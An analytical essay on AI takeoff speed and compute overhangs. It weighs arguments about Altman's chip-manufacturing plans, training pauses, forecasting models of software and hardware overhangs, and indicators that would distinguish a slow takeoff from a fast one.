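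In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to make the strongest version of this case, though neither fully believed it. They agreed that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be safer still, but argued that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk, so an agreement to slow down later would be easier to reach among them than among later leaders. Chips were also scarce relative to what the companies wanted. In later years a computing breakthrough or a surge in investment could suddenly make chips plentiful, and a ban on large training runs would let them accumulate unused.

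One argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then study powerful systems directly and governments, which mostly write rules in response to events, have events to respond to. On these assumptions, it can make sense to reach human-level AI sooner if doing so leaves more time near that level.

In the comments, one reader quantified this tradeoff. If hardware and software contribute equally to progress, a six-month halt in AI work lets three months' worth of hardware progress accumulate, which researchers use up quickly when they resume. The world therefore gains six months now and loses three later, so the argument for speed holds only if the later months are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones. Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed. A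 company that moves earlier may only shorten the time before takeoff.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled annual spending on chip-making equipment. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that this contradicted the 2023 essay, because cheaper and more plentiful chips increase the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

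Defenders of Altman's plan to build chip factories compared it with a world in which nobody invests in AI. If chips halved in price every two and a half years and everyone ignored AI for 20 years, $7 trillion of today's computing power would cost $27 billion, and an ordinary company could buy it all at once. Steady investment now does prevent that very large overhang. But critics replied that OpenAI was already spending heavily, so the relevant comparison was between OpenAI with the factories and OpenAI without them. With the factories, OpenAI would have more chips when a decisive model arrived.

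The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Altman's 2023 argument supports using existing chips for AI sooner, because that leaves fewer to switch over later, but it doesn't support manufacturing more. When he wrote the essay, most of the world's graphics chips were used for something other than AI, so it was easy to confuse using them with making more. The industry has since grown its stock of AI chips several times over, and nearly every dollar it spends on computing now adds to the total.

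One participant in that discussion tested the general claim with two extreme cases. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, human-level AI would arrive the next day, so hurrying everything doesn't always slow the takeoff. If every person on Earth slept for 20 years and then resumed work, the takeoff would be as fast as it would have been without the delay, so delaying everything doesn't always speed it up. The speed of a takeoff changes when one input moves ahead of the others.

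A forecaster built a simple model around this idea for the debate over pausing AI. In the model, takeoff starts when three quantities, each counted in factors of ten, add up to a fixed total: money spent on training, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency. A world that reaches the total by spending more money needs less software progress to get there, so it has more software progress left. Shrinking one overhang therefore always enlarges another. The forecaster assumed the software overhang was the largest and the quickest to use up, because AI researchers can work on it without waiting for factories.

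When companies used up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff, the takeoff's peak speed rose slightly, from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. The forecaster then accounted for bigger training clusters being able to run more copies of the finished model, and using up the overhang faster raised the peak from 24 to 52. A pause that mainly stopped software research had a similar effect to extra investment, since it too left more software progress for the AI researchers to make. If timelines were so long that spending would reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending early made no difference.

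The direction of these results is more credible than their size, since 24 factors of ten a year is absurdly fast and the forecaster called the numbers illustrative. A commenter pointed out a more serious problem: the model treats the investment overhang as a fixed pool, but the world's capacity to make AI chips doubles every couple of years, so waiting lets the pool refill. Including this would help Altman's side. The model also suggests a way to slow takeoff that conflicts with normal business sense. Reaching human-level AI in 2029 with ten very expensive AI researchers could be safer than reaching it in 2030 with 10,000 cheap ones, because the surprise would come from an early, clumsy version that can do little.

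A pause in 2026 would probably have affected the fleet more than the software. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and the company did hold back training runs that summer. Data centre contracts keep running during such a pause. A fleet that grows fourfold a year doubles in six months, so after a six-month halt in training, OpenAI would own twice the chips that its best model had needed. It could then either run twice as many copies of the next model or train it on a much larger cluster. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog made the same objection to limiting training runs without limiting the wider supply of chips, since the gap between the chips a model needs and the chips it could spread to would widen.

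Christiano also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Pausing chip deliveries as well as training would avoid the first problem but not the second. To avoid the second, people would have to keep using the weaker systems for AI research during the pause.

### What would favour each reading

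The clearest evidence on whether the last step is bought or discovered would come from how companies make their large gains. If each big improvement in ability takes a training run several times larger than the last, the formula for a bought model is roughly right, and early investment mostly changes the date of takeoff. If a company reports a big jump from a run no larger than its predecessor, with no increase in computing power per answer, the gain came from an insight. Such a jump would be stronger evidence that early investment makes takeoff faster if rivals with similar fleets took a year to match it. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, which suggests that insights don't stay private for long. If one company finds the decisive idea, several others could therefore be using it on their own fleets within half a year.

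A second indicator is whether the stock of serving chips grows faster than the stock of training chips. When it does, s falls and a training run of any given size leaves behind a bigger fleet. Serving customers took a growing share of OpenAI's computing power between 2024 and 2025, but seems to have taken a shrinking share of Anthropic's over the following year. OpenAI has also designed an inference chip, Jalapeño. Sarah Friar reported in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that, on a public benchmark, it had higher peak output per kilowatt and responded faster than the commercial systems tested. Fleets built from chips like this would have plenty of capacity for running copies, but probably little for a last training run.

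An inference fleet is less alarming if weaker models are already doing professional work on it. Christiano's view predicts that, shortly before human-level AI, companies will be paying for most of that capacity to do jobs that people used to do, at prices close to what the people charged. The rise in rental prices during 2026 fits this, as does demand for tokens growing about three times as fast as the capacity to supply them. If most tokens instead go to chat and entertainment right up until the decisive model arrives, that model can take on far more work that earlier models couldn't do, and switching the fleet to it would be closer to a fast takeoff. Utilisation alone can't distinguish these cases, because a chip can be just as busy answering questions about recipes as designing circuits.

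How often people have to rescue long agent tasks would show whether the missing skills are disappearing one at a time. If OpenAI's figure fell from just over half to a third, then a tenth, over a couple of years, the last model would have little left to add. If the figure stayed high through several generations and then collapsed with one release, that would look much more like Yudkowsky's reactor.

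Spending could also give an early warning. Christiano's test was a tenfold jump in one year, from a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and by that standard the tripling of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 was fast but not alarming. A company suddenly moving most of its serving fleet into a single training run would be a stronger sign, because it would raise training compute within weeks by an amount that Davidson's model spreads over years. Customers would probably notice the shortage of serving capacity before anyone announced the reason.
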